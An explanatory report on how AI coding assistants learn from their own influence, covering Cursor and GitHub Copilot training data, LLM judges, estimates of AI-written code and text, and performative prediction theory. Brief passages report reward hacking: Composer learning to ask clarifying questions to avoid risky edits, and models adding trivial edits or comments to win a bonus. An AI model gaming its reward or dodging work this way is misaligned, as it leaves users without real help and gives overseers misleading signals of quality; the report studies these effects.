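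In the other case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky changes. The share of responses containing an edit would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab's reward of zero for showing nothing creates the same kind of incentive. Cursor wants Tab to hold back when it is unsure, but an agent that avoids hard tasks is of little use.

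Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk when a model trains on live use, but also harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users complain, so each hack becomes "a bug report". Complaints work well for catching broken tool calls and pointless questions, which users do not want, but less well when the model changes what users want. If people come to like the library an agent keeps choosing, its edits persist, dissatisfied messages become rarer, and the model improves on every measure Cursor reports. The argument assumes that the model does not affect what users want, and the experiments on writing assistants suggest that this is only partly true.

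### What GitHub collects

GitHub has also done this on a large scale since 24 April 2026, when its policy of training on data from individual Copilot subscribers on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans took effect. According to GitHub, the data can include prompts, code snippets, suggestions that a user accepted or modified, comments and documentation, file names, repository structure, how the user moved around the repository, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The policy excludes Business and Enterprise accounts and repositories that an enterprise owns.

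Users can opt out in their privacy settings, and GitHub kept the choice of anyone who had already refused to let it use their data for product improvement. According to GitHub's revised terms, opting out stops the collection from that point on. If programmers with strong views about their tools are more likely to opt out, the data will over-represent people who go along with suggestions. GitHub has not published data on who opts out, so this is only a possibility.

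GitHub justified the change with results from a trial. Over the previous year, it had added interaction data from Microsoft employees to its training and had seen higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. This shows that the data helped predict what people accept. It is weaker evidence that the suggestions improved, since a model trained on accepted suggestions should get more acceptances whether or not its suggestions are better. GitHub's announcement also does not describe how the company turns the data into training signals. It could use an accepted suggestion as an example to imitate, as a reward, or only as a check on a new model.

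The loop can also run inside a single organization. In an August 2024 test release, GitHub (2024) let companies fine-tune a private Copilot model on their own repositories and, if they chose, on records of their developers' prompts and Copilot's suggestions. Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organizations. Such a model would fit local conventions better, but it would learn from a much smaller group of people, nearly all of whom see its suggestions, so fewer unassisted choices would balance the influence of those suggestions.

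### Labels that a model writes

GitHub first trained the model for Copilot's next edit suggestions on internal pull requests, but it was so cautious that it performed worse than an ordinary language model. A pull request contains the finished change but not the order of the edits, and it has almost no examples of when to suggest nothing. GitHub then recorded internal volunteers' editing sessions, and a model trained on these was the first to beat the ordinary ones. GitHub does not say whether the volunteers had an assistant switched on, so even this initial data may include edits that an assistant suggested.

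In 2026 Microsoft's teams replaced three Copilot models with one that completes code at the cursor, edits nearby lines and suggests changes further away. They wanted it to propose several related edits at once, but most of their recorded examples contained only one edit, so they filled the gap partly with pseudolabels, which are training targets that a model writes in place of a person.

Suppose the recorded example is a programmer renaming a function from `load_sales` to `load_orders`. The procedure marks that change as done and runs the team's strongest model at the time on the updated code. If the model changes the line that calls the function, and the edit passes checks on its form, the procedure adds it to the example as though the programmer had made it. This repeats until the model proposes nothing, an edit fails the checks, or the example holds ten edits.

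When a function is renamed, its calls have to match, so there is little choice about how to edit them. There is more choice about whether to add a comment or which library to import next, and in those cases the strongest model's habit becomes the next model's training target. This can happen without any user seeing a suggestion, so the feedback loop can close entirely inside the company. A habit should pass on most faithfully in this arrangement, because the added steps include no unaided human choices to dilute it.

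It is unclear how much of Copilot's training works this way. The teams also built longer examples by replaying edits that people had made, using a language model to decide which ones belonged together. The two methods together supplied 8,447 of the 17,454 examples in the first phase of training, but the teams do not give the split. In the second phase, which added code completion, about 84,000 of roughly 180,000 examples were converted from the data of three earlier Copilot models. At least some of these were edits that an earlier model had generated. The teams used them to carry over one model's tendency to complete code at the cursor. A large general-purpose model wrote the targets in three smaller sets of corrected examples. They made up 3 to 4% of the training examples in the first phase and about 16% in the second, where the teams repeated each one between 5 and 50 times.

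### One judge for the data and the reward

Microsoft's teams considered choosing training examples by recorded outcomes alone, but found that simple rules let through weak edits and threw out useful ones. They write that recorded outcomes provide useful signals but do not establish that an edit makes "a coherent, high-quality training label". So they had a general-purpose language model, which they do not name, choose the examples using 14 criteria such as correctness, necessity and fit with the programmer's intent.

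The judge filters the training data and helps set the reward in reinforcement learning, where an edit must score at least 0.8 out of 1 to earn anything. Automatic checks can also reject an edit, for example if code that compiled before no longer compiles. The teams use the same judge for filtering and for the reward so that both follow one standard. But if the judge wrongly rejects a type of edit, it removes examples of that edit from the data and also denies the reward when the model produces one.

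The teams also use acceptances to adjust the judge. They start with recorded situations in which users accepted an earlier model's suggestion, rejected it or received none. The judge grades these examples, then an AI agent studies where the judge's verdicts differ from the recorded outcomes and rewrites the judge's instructions. After 24 rounds, the judge wrongly failed 8.4% fewer examples and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer. The teams measured this on the same examples they had used for the adjustment, so the gain on new ones could be smaller.

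Acceptances can be useful for tuning the judge even though they are unreliable as individual labels. Any one acceptance may be accidental, but accidents average out over many examples, while consistent biases remain. If users tend to accept the first import that works, the judge's instructions will absorb that tendency, and the judge will apply it as a standard of quality. The tuning set also covers only suggestions that earlier models showed to users.

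Replacing a fixed rule with the judge did solve one problem. The rule gave a bonus to each response with more than one edit, to encourage such responses, but the models learned to add meaningless edits, such as trivial comments. In the teams' offline tests, which used the judge, models trained with the bonus had a median acceptance rate of 30.7%, compared with 34.4% for those trained without it. Each group had only nine models, which also differed in other ways, and the teams make no statistical claim about the result. An earlier Copilot completion model also padded its suggestions with comments after its training came to favour length, so GitHub penalized unnecessary comments.

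Test results that don't depend on the judge give some evidence that its rewards taught the model something useful. On a benchmark that runs the finished code against tests, accuracy on multi-line gaps rose from 53.9% before reinforcement learning to 75.9% after its first phase. But the tests check only whether the code works, so they don't measure whether the model's naming, comments or choice of library has moved towards what the judge prefers.

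### Whether judges favour their own style

Language models tend to favour their own output when they act as judges. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on programming problems, where they could run the code to see which tests it failed. They had 12 models judge whether each program passed each test. Among the failures, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own code with how often it wrongly passed code from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 between these two rates would mean no self-preference.

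Eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. Most of these were between 1.2 and 2.2, but GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It made so few mistakes about other models' code that a modest number about its own could produce a huge ratio. The other four judges, including two of Google's Gemma models, showed no clear preference for their own code.

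A model that misunderstands a problem will write the wrong program and may then approve it for the same reason, so these errors may have little to do with taste. But Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to how well a judge could recognize its own output, which suggests that such misunderstandings are not the whole explanation. Combining the votes of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

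In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), language models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced this bias, by about 8%, so they were probably not rewarding a familiar name. The researchers suggest that the judges may share a style with their own answers or prefer the same kinds of evidence. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own.

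These results do not transfer directly to Copilot, because its judge mostly grades the output of a smaller model in training, not its own. They matter more for the corrected examples, where large general-purpose models wrote and approved the edits. They may also matter for the reward, because reinforcement learning moves a model towards whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge favours its own way of writing code, the trained model will pick up that style and suggest it to users. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

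Microsoft's teams could test whether the judge affects the model's coding style by training two copies of the model with judges from different model families, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the names, comments and libraries in the code each copy suggests. If the copies settled on different styles, the difference would have come from the judges, regardless of what the programmers wanted. The teams acknowledge that they did not vary the strength of the judge, so they cannot say how much its strength contributed to the improvement.

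## How much public code and text AI has written

Models learn from earlier models through public text and code only if assistants wrote some of it. Public files seldom show which lines came from an assistant, so researchers must estimate the share. Some train a classifier to recognize AI-written code. Others count the signatures that certain tools leave, or look for words that suddenly became common after the release of ChatGPT. Companies also publish figures about their own code. These figures measure different things and range from under a tenth to three quarters or more.

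### Training a classifier on code

Training a classifier to detect AI-written code requires examples known to be written by people and examples known to be written by a model. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, took Python functions that programmers had put on GitHub in 2018, before capable code models existed, and added human solutions from two later sets of programming problems. They had one language model describe each function in English and a second write a new function from the description. Because the second model never saw the original, it was less likely to copy the programmer's wording.

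The researchers fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT, a model pretrained on code, on both sets to predict whether a person or a model wrote a function. On functions held back from training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.96, meaning it would score a random AI-written function higher than a random human-written one 96% of the time.

Daniotti (2026), published in *Science*, analysed more than 30 million commits that 160,097 developers made between 2019 and the end of 2024. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions contributed by developers in the United States. The share was 23 to 24% in Germany and France, 20% in India, and lower still in Russia and China. Developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced for 27%. An earlier draft, which covered 80 million commits, found a similar US share of 30.1%.

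The 29% applies only to new Python code in the United States. In the draft, the researchers counted a function only if a commit changed more than 80% of its lines, which leaves out older functions and small edits. The study covers the other five countries with samples of 2,000 developers a year and gives no worldwide figure. Since all five were below the United States, the worldwide share for Python was probably lower than 29% at the time. Coding agents have spread since 2024, so the share is probably higher today.

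### Correcting for detector errors

A detector makes two kinds of mistake: it misses some AI-written functions and it wrongly flags some human ones. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-written functions it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human functions it flags. If the true AI share is y, the share q that the detector flags is

q = TPR × y + FPR × (1 − y)

Solving for y gives the correction that Daniotti and colleagues used throughout:

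y = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a detector flags 30% of functions, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, the true share of AI-written functions is (30 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 25%. For example, if 250 of 1,000 functions are AI-written, the detector correctly flags 225 of them and wrongly flags 75 of the other 750, which makes 300 flagged functions, or 30%.

The correction works only if the error rates measured on test examples also hold for the code being studied. The same 30% would mean a true share of 20% if the false positive rate were really 15%, or 33% if the true positive rate were really 70%. Daniotti reports that the classifier was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with chatbots, though retraining it on newer models' code helped. If the classifier missed a larger share of AI code on GitHub than in the test set, the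 29% is too low.

Errors in a detector's estimated false positive rate matter most when AI has written little of the code. If a detector flags 12% of functions and its false positive rate is 10%, the implied share written by AI is 2.5%. If the false positive rate were really 12%, that share would be zero.

Detectors for ordinary English can be much less accurate than Daniotti's classifier. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, tested eight of them on code comments, the notes programmers write to explain their code. The test set had 702 comments by language models and 225 from files last changed before 2021. The table shows the error rates of four detectors, and the true share of AI-written comments that each would imply if it flagged half of a new collection.

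| Detector | AI comments flagged | Human comments flagged | True share if it flags 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 16% | 64% |
| Binoculars | 79% | 32% | 39% |
| Rank | 74% | 48% | 8% |
| DetectGPT | 65% | 56% | below zero, so impossible |

DetectGPT flags human comments almost as often as AI-written ones. The correction divides by the difference between the two rates, which is less than 9 percentage points here, so it multiplies any error in the flagged share by more than 11. Ji and colleagues also chose each detector's cutoff using these comments, so the error rates on other comments are probably higher.

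### Predictable code that people wrote

Ji and colleagues then ran DetectCodeGPT, a detector of AI-written code, on eight established repositories as they stood each October from 2021 to 2025. One was go-github, a library that lets programs written in Go communicate with GitHub. The detector flagged 82% of its code in 2021 and 70% in 2025. People must have written nearly all of the 2021 code, because Copilot had only just appeared and ChatGPT didn't come out until the following year.

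DetectCodeGPT identifies AI-written code without training on labelled examples. It uses a language model to measure how predictable a piece of code is, inserts random spaces and line breaks, and measures again. AI-written code tends to be more predictable to a language model, so these changes usually reduce its predictability more than that of human code.

But people write predictable code too. When Ji and colleagues sorted a sample of the flagged go-github code by hand, 62% was tests, which check that other code works, and 37% was interfaces, which define how other programs call the library. Such code repeats the same patterns, and 98% of the flagged files contained passages that also appeared elsewhere in the repository. The detector may also have flagged the code because its language model had trained on go-github, which would make the code predictable whoever wrote it.

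The detectors had similar trouble with comments. In Zap, a logging library, three of the detectors flagged nearly every comment. About 72% of the flagged comments the researchers sampled there were authorship notes, licences and similar details. Copyright notices are highly predictable because programmers copy them from file to file.

The correction does not work for the go-github figures. If people wrote all the code in 2021, the false positive rate that year was 82%. Applying that rate to 2025, with a true positive rate of 90%, gives an AI-written share of (70 − 82) / (90 − 82), or −150%. The false positive rate must therefore have changed, probably because the mix of code in the repository changed.

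Ji and colleagues warn against reading the early figures as AI use, and treat them as a baseline for measuring change. The changes are also hard to interpret. For example, the flagged share fell from 57% to 38% in Guava and from 41% to 26% in Kafka during years when AI use was growing quickly. The researchers suggest that developers may have come to use AI more selectively, or that newer models write code that the detector misses. Each yearly snapshot also combines new code with everything the project has kept from earlier years.

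A detector of AI-written code should find almost none in code from before the tools existed. Daniotti and colleagues report a corrected share of about zero for 2020, which is good evidence that their method does not mistake older human code for AI output. It is weaker evidence that the method classifies human code from 2024 correctly, because programmers had by then been exposed to ChatGPT for two years.

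### Signatures and admissions

Some coding tools leave a record when they contribute. Claude Code can add a line to a commit naming Claude as a co-author, and Copilot's coding agent opens pull requests from its own account. These records are much stronger evidence of AI involvement than a classifier's prediction, but many uses of AI leave none.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, searched 2,135 public repositories from 224 organizations for signs of AI agents. The study included all public repositories from 179 AI developers, but only the AI projects of 45 larger organizations, such as Google and Microsoft. The signs were signatures in commits, pull requests from agents' accounts, and branches (separate lines of work within a project) with names that agents typically use, such as those starting with "codex/".

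They found these signs in 17.2% of the pull requests submitted in the second quarter of 2026. When they gave more weight to repositories with more regular contributors, the share was 16.8%, up from 10.3% in the previous quarter and 3.0% in the last quarter of 2025. It was zero in the first quarter of 2024, before the agents they searched for existed. Pull requests with these signs were longer than average and, with the same weighting, contained 22.5% of the submitted lines.

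Branch names are the least reliable of these signs, because a person can also start a branch name with "claude/". When the researchers checked samples in which the name was the only sign their search had found, they found other evidence of an agent for 95% of the "codex/" branches but only 42% of the "claude/" ones. Requiring other evidence for the doubtful names lowered the total by only about 0.1 points.

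The 17.2% is a lower bound on AI use in these repositories. Autocomplete leaves no signature, so a search for signatures would miss the accepted pandas import. OpenAI's Codex command-line tool adds no signature by default, and some projects combine all the commits in a pull request into one, which can erase the signatures.

The share across all of GitHub could be below 17%, even though the true share in this sample is probably above it. Bodkin and colleagues included an organization only if at least five of its pull requests, or 0.1% of them, showed visible signs of AI use. This removed organizations whose working methods hide these signs, but also any that hardly use AI. The sample also consists of organizations that build AI, whose staff probably use it more than most programmers do.

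Some of the rise from 3% to 17% in two quarters probably reflects programmers moving from autocomplete, which leaves no signature, to agents, which often do, so AI use itself may have grown more slowly. Among 337 regular contributors, the typical person with signed AI work submitted 3.0 times as many lines per quarter in mid-2026 as in early 2024, while the typical person without any submitted 2.3 times as many. Unsigned AI use could explain part of the second group's growth, although the projects may also have become busier for other reasons.

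Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, searched more widely and found 29 tools that leave identifiable traces in logins, email addresses, author names or co-author lines. They collected more than 300,000 commits with these traces but did not compare them with all other commits, so their count does not give AI's share of the total. They also found that AI-written code can be concentrated in a single project, such as a compiler that Anthropic published, where Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks.

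Programmers also credit AI in comments, such as "generated by ChatGPT". Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026) collected 35,361 such comments from Python and JavaScript files for *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*. Some matches were false, such as a comment by a programmer named Claude. The researchers discarded 173 of these while assembling 500 valid comments to label by hand. GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 files per query, so counting the results does not give the total number of such comments.

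Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, began with 44,616 files whose comments mentioned an AI tool and kept 19,816 after filtering. They point out that AI-assisted files often mix AI-written and human code, and that a comment may apply to only one function. Such comments are useful for studying what AI-written code looks like, but they are a poor measure of how much code AI has written, because most people who accept a suggestion have no reason to mention it.

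### What companies report

Companies that build AI report much higher figures. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. These figures have risen quickly. Ji and colleagues cite earlier statements that put the share at 25% at Google in 2024 and 20 to 30% at Microsoft in 2025.

A company can keep exact records of what its tools wrote, but headline percentages don't make clear how it counted. It might count characters that programmers accepted, lines that survived review, or every line in a change that an agent submitted. It must also decide how to count lines that a programmer accepted and then rewrote. All four companies sell AI coding tools, so they have a commercial reason to prefer definitions that produce higher percentages.

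Daniotti finds it encouraging that the 29% estimate is close to the shares Microsoft and Amazon had claimed. This is weak support because the estimate covers open-source Python, while the companies' figures cover mostly private code in many languages. Those figures also matter little for the corpus route, because most of the companies' code is never published.

### Estimates for text

For text, researchers can estimate the AI share of a whole collection without judging any single document. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University treat the collection as a mixture of human and AI text. They measure how often words occur in text from before ChatGPT and in text that a model produced, then find the mixture that best fits the new collection. For each word w, the expected frequency is

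P(w) = (1 − α) × P_human(w) + α × P_AI(w)

where α is the AI share. Suppose a word occurs in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI-written ones, and a new collection has it in 2% of sentences. Then α is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 25%. This is the same calculation as the correction for detector errors, with the word acting as a very weak detector. Combining many words makes the estimate steadier.

In a study of scientific papers up to September 2024, Liang and colleagues estimated that models had substantially modified up to 22% of the text in computer science, but at most 9% in mathematics. For late 2024, they also estimated about 18% in consumers' complaints about financial companies and up to 24% in corporate press releases. These estimates depend on word frequencies in the model-written text used for comparison, which would fit less well if writers used a different model or asked it only to fix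 their grammar.

Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated model use without needing model-written examples by adapting the idea of excess deaths, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. Using more than 15 million abstracts of biomedical papers, they projected how often each word should have appeared in 2024 and compared this with how often it did appear. If a word should have appeared in 4% of abstracts but appeared in 12%, then models must have helped with at least 8% of abstracts, provided that nothing else changed how people write. The true share could be higher because many abstracts written with a model would not contain that word. They calculated that authors had used models for at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, and for up to 40% in some groups of papers.

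That lower bound depends on people's own vocabulary following its earlier trend, and the spread of "delve" in unscripted podcasts suggests that it did not. Authors may therefore have written some of the extra words in abstracts without AI. Authors who avoid such words can also delete them from text a model wrote, which would make AI use appear to fall.

The best-known estimates for web pages come from companies that sell search-marketing services. Ahrefs ran a detector on 900,000 pages that had appeared in April 2025 and reported that 74% contained some AI-written text, but only 2.5% were written entirely by AI. Graphite ran a different detector on a sample of English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and estimated that AI had generated about half of new articles since late 2024. Ahrefs counted pages with any AI-written text, while Graphite counted articles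 that were mostly AI-written, so the two figures are hard to compare. Both also depend on the detectors' error rates, which readers cannot check on the same pages.

Both figures also cover only new pages. Suppose an archive holds 100 million human-written pages and gains 10 million a year, half of them AI-written. AI-written pages would make up 4.5% of the archive after one year (5 million of 110 million) and 8.3% after two. A developer who trains on the whole archive would use a far smaller share of AI text than one who trains mainly on recent pages to keep a model up to date.

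### Why detection may get harder

Detectors rely on differences between human and model writing, and the feedback loop tends to reduce those differences. If people adopt the style of their assistants, more of their own work looks AI-written and the false positive rate rises. Suppose AI writes 25% of new functions, and the detector again has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. If the false positive rate then rises to 20%, the detector flags 37.5% of the functions. A researcher who still corrects with the old 10% would report that AI wrote 34%, although its share is still 25%.

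Models may also come to write more like people, which would lower the detector's true positive rate. If that rate fell to 70% while the false positive rate stayed at 10%, the detector would flag 25% of the functions, and the old correction would give an estimate of 19%. A rising false positive rate would push the estimate up and a falling true positive rate would push it down, so the estimate could stay level while both rates got worse.

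AI-written code may already differ less from human code in practice than in the laboratory. Mao and colleagues compared AI-written code in real projects with older human code of similar size from the same repositories. On more than 50 measures, the differences were much smaller than earlier experiments had found. The researchers suggest that developers use AI carefully on real tasks. If so, a detector trained on functions that a model wrote in one attempt, without a programmer's edits or a project's conventions, may miss much of the AI code that people publish.

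Researchers could keep a detector accurate by repeatedly testing it on recent code of known origin. AI-written code is easy to produce for this purpose, but recent human code is harder to find. Code from 2018 is almost certainly human, but it does not show how people write after years of using assistants. A better test would use code that programmers write today with the assistant off, under conditions that researchers can verify. Even that code could include style that programmers picked up from the models, and a detector would have to recognize it as human.

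### From published work to training data

Even a perfect estimate of the AI share of published work would not give the AI share of a model's training data, because developers remove duplicates and filter what they collect. The effect depends on which work they remove. If a fraction s of the published files is AI-written, and the developer keeps a fraction kA of those files and a fraction kH of the human ones, the AI share after filtering is

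s × kA / (s × kA + (1 − s) × kH)

Filtering a set of files can lower or raise the share written by AI. In a set of 1,000 files, 300 of them AI-written, removing duplicates might discard half the AI-written files and a fifth of the human ones. That would leave 150 AI-written and 560 human files, and the AI share would fall from 30% to 21%. If a quality filter kept 90% of the AI-written files and half the human ones from the same 1,000 files, 270 and 350 would remain, and the share would rise to 44%. The numbers are illustrative, but either outcome is plausible. Models may produce many near-copies of common programs, which deduplication would remove. They also write tidy code in a current style, which a filter for modern, idiomatic code like the one GitHub described would tend to keep.

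Filtering repositories by popularity could also affect how much AI-written code ends up in training data. Liu and colleagues first identified 587,118 repositories with possible AI-signed commits. A developer who required at least 100 stars would keep only 12,770 of them, about 2%. That would not necessarily lower the AI share, because most human-written repositories have few stars too, and the popular projects may be much larger.

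The result also depends on the unit of counting. Models train on tokens, so a long file counts for more than a short one. In the repositories that Bodkin and colleagues studied, AI's visible share was about a third larger when they counted lines instead of pull requests. Model developers can also repeat some sources during training, which changes the share.

Outsiders can estimate how much of a public dataset AI has written by running a detector on the files that remain after filtering, using error rates measured on files that passed the same filters. For a commercial model, usually only the developer can do this, because few companies publish their training data.

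## What repeated retraining converges to

Over many rounds of training on data partly written by earlier models, the first model's habits could fade, settle at some level, or grow until they replace the alternatives. Knowing how much of the data earlier models wrote is not enough to predict which will happen. The theory of performative prediction gives conditions for each outcome, but its results are proofs about simplified systems, so they describe an assistant only as far as it meets their assumptions.

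### Stable and optimal models

The theory began with *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020). Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source, but this paper lets the source depend on the model in use. Its distribution map, D, gives the distribution of data, D(θ), that appears once someone deploys a model with parameters θ. For a coding assistant, D(θ) would describe the code that programmers write while version θ runs in their editors. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey the theory's later development.

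A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts an example z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ)

Each retraining step finds the model with the lowest loss on the data that the current model produces. A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data it produces. A developer can check stability with the data at hand. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that optimality is harder to check, because the developer would have to compare every candidate on the data that candidate would produce.

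Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose probability of heads depends on the prediction. Suppose it would land heads 60% of the time if nobody made a prediction, and a model that predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ changes the real probability to 0.6 + 0.2θ. If the developer trains on unaided tosses, the model predicts 60%. Deploying it raises the real probability to 62%, so the next model predicts 62%, which raises the real probability to 62.4%, and so on. Retraining converges to a model that predicts 62.5%, which is stable because deploying it makes the real probability 62.5%.

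The optimal model, judged by squared error, predicts about 66.7%, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. Predicting too high makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. In general, if the unaided chance of heads is 0.5 + μ and the model's influence is ε, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). They coincide only when the model has no influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe learning and steering as two ways to lower performative risk. Learning fits the model to the world as it is, while steering moves the world to where the model fits better. The optimal coin model does some of both.

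### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model when the data respond weakly enough to the model. Their theorem requires the data's sensitivity to the model to be less than the strong convexity constant of the loss divided by its smoothness constant.

- Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The researchers measure movement by the earth mover's distance, the least work it would take to reshape one distribution into another if both were piles of earth.
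- Curvature, γ, is how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. With a steeply curved loss, a small change in the data cannot move the best model far. Mathematicians call this property strong convexity.
- Smoothness, L, limits how abruptly an example's pull on the parameters can change when the example itself changes a little. (Perdomo and colleagues write it as β, a letter that Hardt uses for feedback strength.)

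If a developer retrained from two different starting models, each round would multiply the distance between them by at most εL/γ. When this ratio is below 1, every starting point leads to the same stable model. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of the original. In the coin example the ratio is 0.2, so each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance.

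The theorem fails if any condition is missing. Without curvature, even a tiny influence can prevent convergence. Suppose θ must lie between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and the outcome y is εθ. The best θ is −1 when y is positive and 1 when y is negative, so retraining flips between the two extremes forever. Without smoothness, a slight shift in the data can move the best model a long way, and Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can again fail to converge. If the influence is too strong (εL/γ ≥ 1), each correction can cause a shift at least as large as the one it corrected.

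Sensitivity also has no finite value when the data change abruptly in response to the model. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less. The retrained model's predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. As a real case of such a jump, Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite Wisconsin public schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The students' actual chance changes abruptly at that cutoff.

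In the 1950s, the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon argued that if outcomes respond continuously to predictions, at least one prediction is stable, meaning that it comes true when it is made. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the argument using a square graph with the prediction along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the prediction. Continuity does not guarantee that there is only one stable prediction, or that retraining will find one.

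### When the model's influence is strong

An assistant may have more than a weak influence on what people write. Hardt therefore asks what happens when the model matters more than anything else, provided that some part of the outcome does not depend on it. He calls that part the stable signal. In his simplest case, the average outcome is

outcome = αf* + βf

where f is the model's prediction, f* is the stable signal, α is the signal's strength and β is the feedback strength. His example is a video site that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. The quality of a video is a stable signal, but the site also shows videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them for longer.

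Hardt adds regularization, a penalty on large predictions whose size the developer sets with a number δ. Developers usually apply such penalties to stop a model from memorizing its training data, but here the penalty restrains the feedback. With squared error, each retraining gives

f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ)

and the predictions approach the fixed point

αf* / (1 + δ − β)

whenever β, ignoring its sign, is smaller than 1 + δ. Without a penalty, a feedback strength of 1 leaves no fixed point at all, because each round adds the same amount to the last prediction.

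Suppose the stable parts of two videos' watch times are 3 minutes and 1 minute, and every predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes of watching. The first model gets the order wrong and predicts 1 and 5. Retraining without a penalty gives 4.5 and 8.5, then 9.75 and 13.75, and the predictions keep growing without limit. Retraining with a penalty of δ = 1 gives 2.25 and 4.25, then 3.19 and 3.69, then 3.89 and 3.27. The order is right by the third round, and the predictions approach 6 and 2, the same three-to-one ratio as the stable parts.

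The penalty works because it shrinks the old prediction in every round, so the effect of the first model fades. The stable signal shrinks too, but it enters again each round in the same proportions, so the predictions end up with the right relative sizes. Their absolute values are too low. When the model predicts 6 and 2 minutes, visitors watch for 12 and 4.

If only the ranking matters, a developer can instead normalize the predictions, rescaling them all to a fixed overall size before each deployment. The model's contribution to the next round is then limited to β, while the stable signal contributes α in the same direction every time. Hardt measures the gap between the direction of the predictions and that of the signal by the tangent of half the angle between them. Each round multiplies this tangent by at most β/(α + β), however large β is, unless the first model points in exactly the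 opposite direction from the signal.

Convergence can be slow. In Hardt's example, a click depends 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. Repeated retraining would eventually rank items by quality, but each round would remove only 10% of the remaining error, so halving the error would take seven rounds. With one release every four months, that is more than two years, and people's preferences may change in that time.

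Recovering the right direction also depends on feedback being equally strong everywhere. Hardt shows that when it varies, each prediction has its own fixed point, and the proportions can be distorted. Suppose the stable parts of two code snippets are 5 and 4 uses a week, but their feedback strengths are 0.2 and 0.6, meaning people are more easily led to the second. Without a penalty, retraining settles at 5/0.8 = 6.25 uses for the first and 4/0.4 = 10 for the second, which reverses the order. A penalty of δ = 2 would restore the original order, at 1.79 against 1.67, but a smaller one might not. A developer would need some idea of how much the feedback varies to choose a large enough penalty.

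### Two idioms and two ways of suggesting

An invented example shows how far these results carry over to autocomplete. Suppose programmers can write a common operation using an old idiom or a new one, and that 60% of new code would use the new idiom if nobody had an assistant. The assistant decides half of all cases, meaning that in those cases the code follows its suggestion whatever the programmer would have typed. After each round, the developer retrains on the latest code. The share of new code that uses the new idiom is then

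next share = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × (share of suggestions that use the new idiom)

If the assistant suggests each idiom as often as it appeared in the training data, the share settles at 60%. Starting from 40%, it rises to 50%, 55% and 57.5%, halving the remaining gap each time. Starting from 55%, it rises to 57.5% and then 58.75%. This is Hardt's recursion with f* = 60%, α and β both 0.5, and no penalty, so the fixed point is 30% / (1 − 0.5) = 60%. The assistant slows the spread of the new idiom but does not change its final share.

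Small errors in copying the proportions cause limited drift. Taori and Hashimoto prove that if each model's output differs from its training data by at most δ (here an error, not Hardt's penalty), the total drift stays below (m + k)/m × δ, where m and k are the numbers of human and model examples added in each round. When the two are equal, the drift is at most twice the error. If the assistant always suggested the new idiom 2 percentage points less often than it appeared in the data, the idiom's share of the data would settle at 58% and its share of suggestions at 56%, four points below what programmers would choose. The method of choosing output mattered in their language generation experiments, where sampling was much more stable than beam search, which looks for the most likely whole continuation.

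If the assistant always suggests whichever idiom is more common in its training data, the result depends on the starting share. From a start of 40%, it suggests only the old idiom, so the new one's share falls to 0.5 × 60% = 30% and stays there. From a start of 55%, it suggests only the new idiom, and the share rises to 30% + 50% = 80%. The programmers' preferences are the same in both cases, and the starting shares differ by only 15 points. In the first case, 30% of all new code uses the old idiom but would have used the new one without the assistant.

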